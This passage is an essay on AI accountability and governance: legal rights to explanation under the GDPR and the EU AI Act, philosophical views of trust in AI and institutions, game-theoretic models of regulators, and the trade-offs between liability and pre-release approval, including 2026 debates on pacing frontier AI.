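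Abiri calls opacity a "legitimacy defect" because people who cannot see the grounds for a decision tend to regard it as arbitrary, even when it is correct. The evidence comes from work by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which suggests that people are more willing to accept decisions that go against them if the authority explains itself clearly and treats them with respect.

When nobody can explain an individual output, Abiri would accept substitutes for an explanation. The operator could publish stable principles stating what the system is meant to do and what it will not do. It could also send a short letter in plain language when a decision has serious consequences, and give people a predictable way to have someone review the decision. Abiri also wants operators to keep a public log of changes to the system and give notice of important ones, because the published principles might otherwise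 describe a version that no longer exists.

But aiming for acceptance is risky. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people in China see policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate. Abiri takes this as evidence that public, stable rules help, and warns that companies may adopt procedures for show that change nothing. The study also suggests, however, that people can accept power whose holders have done little to deserve acceptance. Abiri's argument gives a company a prudent motive to offer reasons, though showing that the company owes them takes something like Lazar's argument.

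The same worry suggests judging the substitutes by whether they change decisions. An appeal channel that never reverses anything offers no real recourse, even if its replies are polite. Abiri would have operators publish the number of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed, so that outsiders could see whether appeals have any effect.

### A phone contract in Vienna

European law has had to turn these ideas into rules that companies can follow. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the firm had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score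 that contradicted the assessment by showing very good credit.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm claimed trade secrecy and lost in 2019, but the city of Vienna then declined to enforce the decision because, it said, the firm had already told her enough. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the firm should give her her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought it should also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check all this.

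The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her personal data it used and how. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from this duty. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to help people use their right under the GDPR to contest a purely automated decision, which they can hardly do without knowing how it was made.

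The Court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. It also held that EU law does not permit a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

Rudin complained that nobody knew whether the GDPR required explanations to be faithful to the underlying model. The words "actually applied" largely settle that question, but they do not let CK verify what the company tells her. This matters because the first explanation in her case was easy to understand but did not fit the decision. She may have to depend on a judge or regulator to check. Rudin also has doubts about explanations of the kind the Court suggested, such as telling an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan. The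 smallest change that reverses a decision can differ from person to person, and it does not show how to account for facts the model never received.

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) identifies four purposes that reasons serve in law: improving decisions, making due process possible, affirming the human agency of both parties, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. It argues that the explanations software generates for users probably cannot serve these purposes. CK's ruling is mainly about due process, and a sentence telling her which facts would have changed her score could help with that, but it would do much less to show that the scoring was fair. The ruling also came more than five years after she first won, in a dispute over ten euros a month, which suggests that few people will enforce the right to an explanation on their own.

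### The AI Act's right to explanation

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the limits of that category are uncertain. According to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach GDPR* (2025), an Austrian court has asked whether it includes an online shop's automatic refusal to let a customer pay by instalments because of their credit rating.

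Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions even when a person takes part in making them. Its current text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system, rather than its maker, must provide them. A bank could therefore owe a borrower an explanation of a decision that drew on a model it had bought and did not understand, although it would not have to explain the model's inner workings.

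The right in Article 86 covers only the areas listed in an annex to the Act, except critical infrastructure, and other EU or national laws can restrict it. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the annex includes assessing people's creditworthiness. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc takes this to mean that it gives way to the GDPR. CK would therefore gain little from it. The patient would also gain little, because no organisation has made a decision about her.

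Timing is another difficulty. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law postponed the rules for classifying the annex's systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Those rules are in a different chapter from Article 86, so the postponement does not formally cover the right to explanation. But it is unclear how someone could use the right before the classification it depends on is in force.

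National courts have already begun asking what Article 86 means. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad* (2025) records that a Bulgarian court, in a dispute over unpaid phone bills, asked about a customer's right to know how a company had calculated automated invoices. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the court also asked whether a consumer must pay part of the legal costs if the company explained itself only after the case had begun. In another reference, reported by EU Law Radar, a court asks whether it is enough under the article that an expert has verified the AI's result using professional skill and experience. Someone who thinks tested reliability is enough might well say yes, but on Lazar's view the answer should be no, because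 the affected person learns from the expert's approval that the result is right, not which rules produced it.

### Do human officials do any better?

People often invent respectable reasons after they have made up their minds. If a judge's stated reasons may have little to do with how she reached her decision, it seems unfair to hold software to a higher standard. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) recommends holding AI, for now, to a standard similar to the one for humans, and describes this as technically feasible in general but sometimes burdensome.

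Lazar replies that institutional reasons are not reports of private thoughts. An official can say which procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her to decide, and others can check all of this against the file. Abiri similarly argues that having to state reasons disciplines officials and gives reviewers something to examine. This seems right. A refusal letter that cites two missed payments is useful even if the clerk disliked the applicant, because an applicant who missed none can show that the letter is wrong. A letter about an automated decision is useful in the same way if its reasons commit the organisation to something checkable. A chatbot's fluent account of its own reasoning can sound like a judge's without doing so.

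### Where simple models may be less accurate

Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and past convictions. Images are harder because a single pixel means little. For these, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, and classifies a bird by how closely its head or throat resembles those of known species. Such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. But the network learns its own measure of resemblance, so a birdwatcher can see which two throats it matched but not why they counted as alike. This makes it more open than a black box, though much less open than a model made of three rules about age and prior offences.

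Evidence from 2018 about rearrest, credit and birds is also a weak guide to systems that converse or write software, for which nobody has a readable equivalent of similar ability. Rudin had found no high-stakes task that needed a complete black box, but accepted that some might exist. Even the stricter of the two proposed laws would permit a black box where it is more accurate, so the lack of a readable equivalent is an objection to a general ban, which Rudin does not propose. There is still the question of what to do when a readable model is slightly less accurate. A court might reasonably accept a few more errors in return for rules that defendants can check, but it should first find out how many more, and who would suffer them. Lazar's argument avoids this problem because an institution can disclose its rules, data and chain of approval without simplifying the model.

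### Gaming

If people know how a system works, some will try to game it. Rudin answers that a system people can game is usually badly designed. Paying off debts should raise a credit score, and a borrower who pays them off to get a better score has also become a better risk. The three rules on rearrest are hard to game, because people can't change their age and can avoid having more than three priors by no longer offending.

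The answer is much weaker for fraud detection. If a bank reviews every transfer above a certain amount, a thief who learns the figure will send slightly less without becoming any more honest. Lazar concedes that secrecy is sometimes necessary, and proposes that the operator explain the system privately to the public's representatives, as an army might explain its targeting to a parliamentary committee without informing the enemy. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets when it let judges and regulators see information that a customer might not. Either arrangement gives the reasons to somebody who can assess them, but the person whose transfer the bank has blocked still can't assess them and has to trust whoever did.

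## The view that trust belongs to institutions, not machines

A customer whose bank blocks a transfer for secret reasons has to trust whoever reviewed those reasons for him. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that trust in AI is always trust in the people or institutions responsible for it. In their view, the patient relies on her chatbot, but she can trust or distrust only the company that sells it and the authorities that supervise the company.

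### Why a machine may be the wrong thing to trust

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI proposed that people should trust AI technology itself as well as its makers. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, replies that AI is not something people can trust. Machines have no goodwill, which Baier's theory of trust requires, and they cannot take the blame for a broken commitment, which other theories require. Some theorists treat trust as merely a prediction of behaviour, which would make it possible to trust machines, but Ryan thinks they are describing reliance.

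According to Ryan, a machine cannot betray anyone either. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur will not run a red light, even though the owner's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. The owner feels let down, but Tavani admits that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, because its program left it no alternative.

Ryan also worries that, in practice, calling AI trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people behind it. Some writers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does, since nobody fully controls it. Ryan finds it absurd that a carmaker could deny responsibility for a crash on those grounds. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt observe that the people who market AI as trustworthy also describe it as beyond its creators' control once it is released.

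Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, goes further, arguing that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that people know how likely it is to do its task and can hold someone to account when it causes damage. Bryson thinks this is possible even if learning systems seem too complex, because banks and governments employ people whose brains are even harder to inspect, and society holds them accountable through records of who did what and why. Bryson therefore argues that software companies should log who changed the code and which data they used, test before release and monitor afterwards, and be liable for damage unless they can prove they took this care.

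Such records help show who was careless. They are less useful for explaining why a neural network gave a particular answer, and they help only if the company hands them over. In 2023 the robotaxi firm Cruise sent American regulators an accident report that did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The claim that people can "know" how likely a system is to work may be true of the engineers, but the patient has only their word for it, so she still has to trust somebody.

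### Trusting a rope

Climbers talk about trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors have said that the ground betrayed them. *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* takes such talk seriously. On Nguyen's account, to trust a thing is to have a settled attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. A novice who hangs from a rope and worries about it relies on the rope without yet trusting it. After enough practice falls, the worry fades and the climber can think about the climb. People have to treat many things this way because they cannot keep questioning everything. They can trust a tool, and feel betrayed when it fails, without the tool having goodwill. The betrayal feels much like that of a failing memory, because something they had made part of their own functioning has stopped working.

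Nguyen responds to the view that the climber really trusts the manufacturer by arguing that someone deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to it since it left the factory. They can't learn this from the manufacturer's good intentions. Similarly, the maker of an adaptive system may have been careful last year, but updates and stored information have changed the system since.

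Nguyen is right that people take this unquestioning attitude to tools, and they will do so however trust is defined. But Nguyen's account describes what trust is and leaves open when it is wise. Nguyen warns of technological gullibility, in which people build new tools into their thinking too readily. If Google Search changes without their noticing, part of how they think changes too. Institutions become more important when people stop questioning a tool, because somebody else then has to question it.

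### Placing trust well

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that increasing trust is the wrong aim, though governments and companies often say they want to do this for AI. As she points out in her 2002 book on trust in bioethics, which Ryan quotes, deceivers often win people's trust and honest people often fail to. More trust is therefore good only if it goes to those who deserve it, and people need evidence they can use to tell who does. A short notice giving the version of the chatbot that pharmacists had tested, the questions they used, and how often it was wrong would help the patient more than 400 pages of test results. A seal of approval that every chatbot carried would not help her choose between them.

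O'Neill also disputes the idea that trust needs goodwill. A patient can trust a doctor for being professional without expecting special kindness. That makes it easier to see how anyone could trust an organisation. *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2023) distinguishes the interpersonal trust people have in friends from social trust, which rests on laws and security technology and lets people deal with strangers. Schneier expects people to mistake chatbots for friends because chatbots converse, and companies to exploit the mistake. A chatbot may recommend a hotel because someone paid the chatbot's maker to promote it. Schneier concludes that the law should regulate the organisations that control AI rather than the AI, and accuses the European Union of doing the reverse. That criticism does not fit the EU's AI Act well, since the Act places duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations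 that use them.

The philosopher Nancy Potter describes a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Ryan agrees that these women may find the employer reliable but not trustworthy. Many regulated companies are probably like this employer. Schneier says that corporations are exactly as immoral as the law and their reputations allow. If the chatbot is safe only because its maker fears a fine, then by Ryan's standard the patient merely relies on the maker too, which is a difficulty for his view. Reliance may be enough for most purposes, provided the fear is well founded. Professional commitment matters more in situations that no rule covers and no inspector will see.

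### How institutions check on people's behalf

Few airline passengers could judge whether a plane is fit to fly. Regulators approve the design, license the pilots and require regular maintenance. After a crash, official investigators publish what went wrong so that other airlines can avoid it. Schneier says he trusts the airline that puts trained and rested pilots in cockpits, rather than the particular pilot.

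Civil engineering works in a similar way. Building codes specify the loads a structure must bear, and a licensed engineer signs the drawings and can lose the licence if they are wrong. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. Federal investigators found and published the cause, a change to the rods holding up the walkways that had doubled the load on a critical connection. Missouri revoked the responsible engineers' licences. Hotel guests today benefit from these codes, licences and investigations even if they have never heard of them.

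The comparison with AI is weaker for two reasons. Crashes and collapses are obvious, but the harm from an AI system's bad advice can go unnoticed, and then nobody can report on it. Buildings also stay mostly the same after inspection, while adaptive AI systems keep changing. Powers, Linnyk and colleagues accept in *The stuff we swim in* that regulation works in fairly static settings, and cite a correlation in many countries between compulsory vehicle inspections and fewer road accidents. This is weak evidence, because countries that can afford inspections may also have better roads. Their example of failure is the CumEx scandal, in which traders used share deals to claim refunds of tax that nobody had paid. Regulators found the loopholes only after traders had begun exploiting them.

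Computer security is a closer comparison, since software changes constantly and attackers look for new weaknesses. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the field's norms to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. They concede that hiding a design can make an attack harder. But the flaws remain for attackers to find, and secrecy keeps out the honest researchers who would have reported them.

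Computer security has a routine for reporting flaws. A researcher who discovers one tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Some companies pay for these discoveries. Publication teaches other designers what to avoid. People who bank online benefit from this even though they cannot follow the research and can hardly opt out of banking. But the routine works only if someone skilled looks for flaws and the maker fixes them. AI may also be harder to fix. A programmer can often fix a security flaw by changing a few lines, but retraining a chatbot to correct one answer can change its answers to other questions.

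### A game with users, makers and regulators

All these arrangements depend on regulators and inspectors doing their jobs. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical game to study when they would. In the game, users choose whether to adopt an AI system, makers choose whether to build it safely, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules. Each encounter involves one user, one maker and one regulator. Players tend to copy members of their own group who are doing better, so successful strategies tend to spread.

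The following payoffs use numbers from the paper's simulations. Adoption is worth 4 to the maker and 4 to the regulator, whose funding depends on it. Safety costs the maker 0.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 to punish an unsafe maker, who loses 1.5. A safe system is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one 4ε, where ε is below 1 and is negative if the system does more harm than good. When the user adopts, the payoffs are:

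| Maker | Regulator | User's payoff | Maker's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Idle | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Idle | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, everyone gets 0, except that safe makers and enforcing regulators still pay their 0.5.

A regulator earns more by not enforcing the rules, whatever users and makers do. Regulators therefore stop enforcing them, and makers then earn 4 by cutting corners but only 3.5 by being safe. Users then adopt unsafe systems if ε is positive and adopt nothing if it is negative. Raising the fine makes no difference, because no regulator imposes it.

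Suppose the government pays regulators a reward of 2 for each unsafe maker they catch. Enforcement against an unsafe maker now earns 5 instead of 3, which beats the 4 for sitting idle. But once the makers have become safe there is nobody left to catch, so regulators go idle and makers start cutting corners again. Users put up with these cycles if even unsafe systems do them some good, and otherwise they tend to stay away. (Alalawi and colleagues also describe a stable state in which makers are safe and regulators idle, but their own payoffs rule it out, since any maker could then gain by cutting corners.)

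The result changes if users can see each regulator's reputation and adopt only systems that a good one supervises. An idle regulator now earns nothing, while one that enforces the rules earns 3.5. Under an enforcing regulator, a maker earns 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by cutting corners, and the user gets 4 by adopting. Nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. For this state to last, two conditions must hold:

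punishment for an unsafe maker > cost of safety

regulator's income from adoption > cost of enforcement

In the simulations, users trust, makers comply and regulators enforce when enforcement costs 0.5. If the cost rises to 5, the second condition fails and this good outcome no longer occurs. Discerning users can then even be worse off, because they reject unsafe systems that would still have done them some good.

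The good outcome can also be hard to reach from a bad start. If x is the share of users who trust and z the share of regulators who enforce, a maker gains from being safe only when

1.5 × x × z > 0.5

More than a third of encounters must therefore involve both a trusting user and an enforcing regulator, and a market with few of either can stay that way.

### What the game assumes

The most important assumption is that users know, without effort or expense and before they choose, which regulators do their jobs. This is close to assuming that O'Neill's problem of usable evidence has been solved. A second assumption is that regulators' income depends on users' choices, as a private certifier's might. An agency with a fixed budget would lose no income when discerning users stayed away. A third is that regulators who enforce the rules always catch unsafe makers, which no real regulator does.

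People can copy successful users only if they can tell who succeeded, which is hard when advice is a credence good. The game also leaves out people who cannot refuse to rely on a system, such as a defendant whose court uses a risk score. The makers in the game, like Potter's employer, comply only when it benefits them. By Ryan's standard, users in the game do not trust anybody, so the game shows how incentives could make reliance safe rather than how trust develops.

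*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the regulators with a fixed penalty and lets users check makers over repeated encounters. It defines trust as checking less often, which is close to Nguyen's idea. In one version, safety costs a maker 0.5 and the penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1. If a user never checks, a maker earns an average of 3.9 per round by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe. A user who checks stops buying after the first bad round, so an unsafe maker earns an average of 0.39 per round over ten rounds.

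When the cost of checking is low, enough users check to keep makers acting safely. At a cost of 0.5 per check, users check less, makers exploit them, and users start checking more again. At a cost of 1, adoption collapses. Occasional checking can therefore make up for weak penalties, if a check reveals the truth. For the patient, an easy check would have to be something like looking up an audit, which again raises the question of whether she can believe the auditor.

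### Who checks the checkers

The patient who could not check the chatbot cannot check its regulator either. Powers and colleagues press this objection when they call it a fairy tale that regulation and certification by themselves create trust in AI, because regulators, like makers, can have aims that do not benefit users.

In aviation, for example, the American regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Passengers could not have known that the regulator's approval was less reliable than it seemed.

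One reply is accreditation, in which another body checks that assessors are competent and independent. The patient cannot inspect that body either, so accreditation does not remove the need for trust. But finding out whether a laboratory has qualified staff and takes money from the companies it tests is much easier than finding out whether a neural network gives safe advice. Accreditation can still miss careless work on one system by a competent laboratory.

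Assessors can also publish their methods. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that assessors register their tests in advance, which would make it harder to drop embarrassing results. They also want a public register of models, so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system. For a chatbot, the entry would have to name the version, or users could mistake a good report on an old version for a report on its update. The patient need not read any of this, as long as some pharmacists and rival researchers do. To make it harder for makers to train their systems to pass a published test, an assessor could borrow from Kerckhoffs and publish the method while keeping the questions secret.

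Rival assessors can expose one another's mistakes. After the second 737 MAX crash, authorities in China and Europe grounded the plane before the American regulator did. Journalists and academics can expose some mistakes too. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators to the game as watchdogs over both makers and regulators, though someone has to pay for good investigations. If makers choose who assesses them, however, the most lenient assessor may win the most business. In Alalawi and colleagues' game, discerning users prevent this by refusing any system that a lax regulator has approved. Defendants and job applicants can't refuse a system, so a court or an employer would have to do so for them.

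## Whether the state should act after harm or before release

Even a diligent regulator has to decide when to step in. Suppose the patient takes the painkiller and ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The law could let the company sell its chatbot freely and make it pay her after the harm, or it could bar the chatbot from answering drug questions until the company has shown that its answers are safe. Most countries do some of each for most products, so the dispute about AI is largely over which approach to rely on more.

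### The case for acting after harm

Those who prefer to act after harm point to existing law. People can sue a company whose carelessness injures them, whether or not it used AI, and laws against fraud and discrimination also apply. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to prevent it and can choose the cheapest way to do so. Officials don't have to predict which systems are dangerous. Competition adds pressure when customers leave sellers with bad records, though less for credence goods, whose buyers can't tell a bad record from a good one.

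Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the problems with the EU's AI Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and that its main faults lie in its design. Makers of high-risk systems can show that they comply by following European technical standards, but the standards bodies have not finished writing them. The same standards have to cover healthcare, policing and education, and Raposo expects a standard that works in one field to be close to meaningless in another. Few organisations are qualified to carry out the required assessments. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a precise figure that only a few leading developers can apply with confidence. In 2026 the EU postponed many of the deadlines, which in Raposo's view prolonged the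 uncertainty and so favoured "those with enough lawyers, money and time to navigate it".

Raposo does not propose replacing the Act with lawsuits. He praises one of the new rules, a ban on AI designed to make intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers had seen a specific problem and fixed it, which supports waiting for evidence of harm before writing a rule. The example is a weaker argument against advance rules in general, because the standards bodies may still finish their work.

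David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, objects more bluntly to rules that apply before release. In September 2026 he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). In November he dismissed a plan for testing the most capable models as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it ought to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that the plan would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but the makers of many small, custom models cannot. For example, a $2 million assessment would take 0.02 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion and 20 percent at one with sales of $10 million.

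The strength of this objection depends on which models the rules cover. A law limited to the most capable models would not apply to a small one that a firm built to sort its post. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, so exempting small models would leave a gap. Loose rules can favour large firms too. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC describes the plan to relax EU rules as deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

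Advance approval also delays benefits. The usual example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs before sale. Williams, Joffe and Slonim (2016), in *Health Options Foreclosed*, argue that the FDA has held back medical breakthroughs, and Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts (2016) attribute its caution to fear of blame when an approved product fails. The victims of a harmful drug are usually more visible than the patients a delayed drug would have saved. An AI regulator would have much the same reason to be too cautious. Members of the Trump administration also raise competition with China, a concern drug regulators seldom face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

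### The case for proof before release

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016) proposes an agency like the FDA that could keep especially complex and risky algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. The agency would also classify algorithms, set standards for their design and performance, and require disclosure. Most algorithms would need no approval, since one that predicts which film or soap someone might like is not necessarily dangerous when it fails.

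Tutt expected lawsuits and criminal law to be inadequate for machine learning, because its failures are hard to predict or explain. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. Its programmers had several theories about the mistake but did not really know the cause, and they had no ready way to teach Watson to avoid it. Tesla also offered competing explanations for a fatal 2016 crash involving its Autopilot system. If the maker can't explain what went wrong, a court will struggle to decide whether the maker was careless.

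An approval requirement can also produce new knowledge. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A drug company cannot sell a drug without approval, whereas rich technology firms can budget for fines. But AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that an AI agency's certification could become box-ticking and that companies could capture the agency, which is close to Sacks's complaint.

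Some people who build AI also want governments to be able to slow it down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, when it appeared in July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no company or country can slow development alone, and they did not call for a stop or a pause. Someone could sign the letter while thinking the present pace is fine, as long as they wanted the means to change it.

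In November Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law for the most capable models. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train such a model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would check these models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the release, or even the training, of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

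Amodei signed a voluntary White House accord on self-policing in September, but he does not think promises are enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that a single company that breaks ranks could endanger the public, however careful the others are. He still opposes a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

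Others who fear grave harm find this far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments seek an international deal. Lifland estimates, with great uncertainty, that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop rather than slow down a little.

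### Who knows more about the risk

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability after harm with regulation beforehand on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run. The first and last usually favour liability, and the other two favour regulation.

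A company normally knows its product better than any official does. Courts need less information than regulators because they measure only harm that has happened, not the risk of future harm. Opacity reduces the company's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Watson's programmers could not explain its mistake, but the makers of such systems still have the test results, the complaints and the staff who did the work. A regulator without the power to demand access to these has to rely largely on guesswork.

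When nobody understands a risk, it matters who has a reason to study it. Liability gives a company a reason to look for faults, but only if it expects to pay for those it misses. It may even prefer not to look if its test results would help a victim prove that it knew of a fault. An approval rule stops a company from selling a system until it has looked for faults. But liability suits adaptive systems better in one respect. A rule about how to build or test a system may be out of date by the time it takes effect, while the duty to pay for harm covers each new version without being rewritten.

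### Whether the firm can pay

Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 million in harm, and its maker could remove the risk for $0.5 million. Prevention is worth 1 percent of $100 million, or $1 million, to society, so the maker should spend the money. But the maker has only $10 million in assets and would go bankrupt if the harm happened. Its expected liability is 1 percent of $10 million, or $0.1 million, so it expects to save $0.4 million by doing nothing. Raising the damages would not help, because the maker already could not pay $100 million. In this example, liability gives a maker a financial reason to remove the risk only if it has more than $50 million to lose.

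This is a problem for Sacks's position. The small firms that can least afford an assessment are also the least able to pay for serious harm, so if the law exempts them from advance rules, the threat of a lawsuit may not restrain them either. Large companies can pay for ordinary injuries, but the attacks and losses of control that worry Amodei could cost more than any company owns, and paying damages would not undo any deaths.

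Adaptation makes large compensation bills more likely, because an update can expose every user to the same new fault on the same day, whereas a careless doctor harms patients one at a time. Opacity makes these bills harder to foresee, because a maker that does not know how its system might fail can't tell how much money to set aside.

### Whether victims can trace the harm

Now give the maker plenty of money, but suppose that victims manage to trace the harm and win in court only one time in five. Its expected liability is 1 percent of one-fifth of $100 million, or $0.2 million, which is still less than the cost of prevention. Courts could multiply the damages by five to make up for the cases that victims never win, but the maker would then need $500 million to pay. In general, a maker that cares only about money takes a precaution when

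cost of precaution < chance of harm × chance of a successful claim × what the maker would pay

For the firm with $10 million, and a one-in-five chance of a successful claim, the right-hand side comes to $20,000.

Opacity and adaptation both lower the chance of a successful claim. The patient's doctors may blame her bleeding on the blood thinner or an old ulcer. If she suspects the chatbot, she has to show that its answer was faulty and that she would not have taken the pill otherwise. By then the company may have replaced the version she used, and asking again may produce a different answer. An applicant rejected by screening software has an even harder time, since she may not know there was anything to trace.

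The law can improve these odds by requiring makers to keep records of versions and outputs, or by shifting the burden of proof, as the EU's new product liability rules do in some cases. Either change would help the patient, who knows she was injured. It would do less for the applicant, or for thousands of people who each lose a little, because few of them will sue however good the records are.

### What each approach costs to run

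A liability system costs little until somebody is hurt, but the resulting cases can be expensive, especially if each side needs experts to explain an opaque AI system. An approval agency has to examine every AI system it regulates, including the safe ones.

Suppose one of ten makers has the 1 percent risk from the example and the other nine have almost none, but nobody knows which one has the risk. Requiring the precaution from all ten would cost $5 million and prevent only about $1 million in expected harm. If the agency could find the dangerous system by testing, only one maker would need to spend the $0.5 million, for a gain of $0.5 million before the cost of the tests. With ten systems to test, approval would be worthwhile only if each test cost less than $50,000. If every maker updated its system once during the period and the agency tested each update too, the limit would fall to $25,000.

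Delaying release also has a cost. If the dangerous system would bring its users $3 million in benefits a year, a two-month delay would cost them $0.5 million and wipe out the gain from preventing the harm. Liability is the better choice on these figures, but that depends on the size of the harm. If the harm were $10 billion instead of $100 million, prevention would be worth $100 million, which would justify even slow and expensive tests.

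Shavell thought that liability suited the risks in a typical lawsuit between private parties, and that the state should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. His *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* shows why it is generally best to use both. Regulators set imperfect standards because they lack knowledge, and liability deters too little because some firms escape suit or can't pay, so each can partly make up for the other's failings. For AI, this suggests leaving a film recommender to ordinary law and testing the most dangerous models before release. The patient's chatbot lies in between, because its maker can probably afford to compensate her, but she may never be able to show that it owes her compensation.

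### Compulsory insurance

Supporters of liability would deal with the problem of bankrupt firms by requiring firms to buy insurance, as most countries require of drivers. If the maker in the example had to buy $100 million of cover, an insurer would charge at least $1 million for it, but very little once the maker had removed the risk. Spending $0.5 million to remove the risk would therefore save the maker about $1 million in premiums. This would give the maker the right incentive without requiring an official to approve the system.

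This works only if the insurer can tell whether the maker has taken the precaution. Otherwise careful and careless makers pay the same premium, and makers have no financial reason to take care. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* raises the broader worry that insurance could undermine the law by protecting people from the penalties that deter them. With an opaque system, the insurer would have to test it or hire somebody who could, and so would do much of what Tutt wanted an agency to do before release. It might do this well, because it would lose customers if it were too strict and money if it were too lax.

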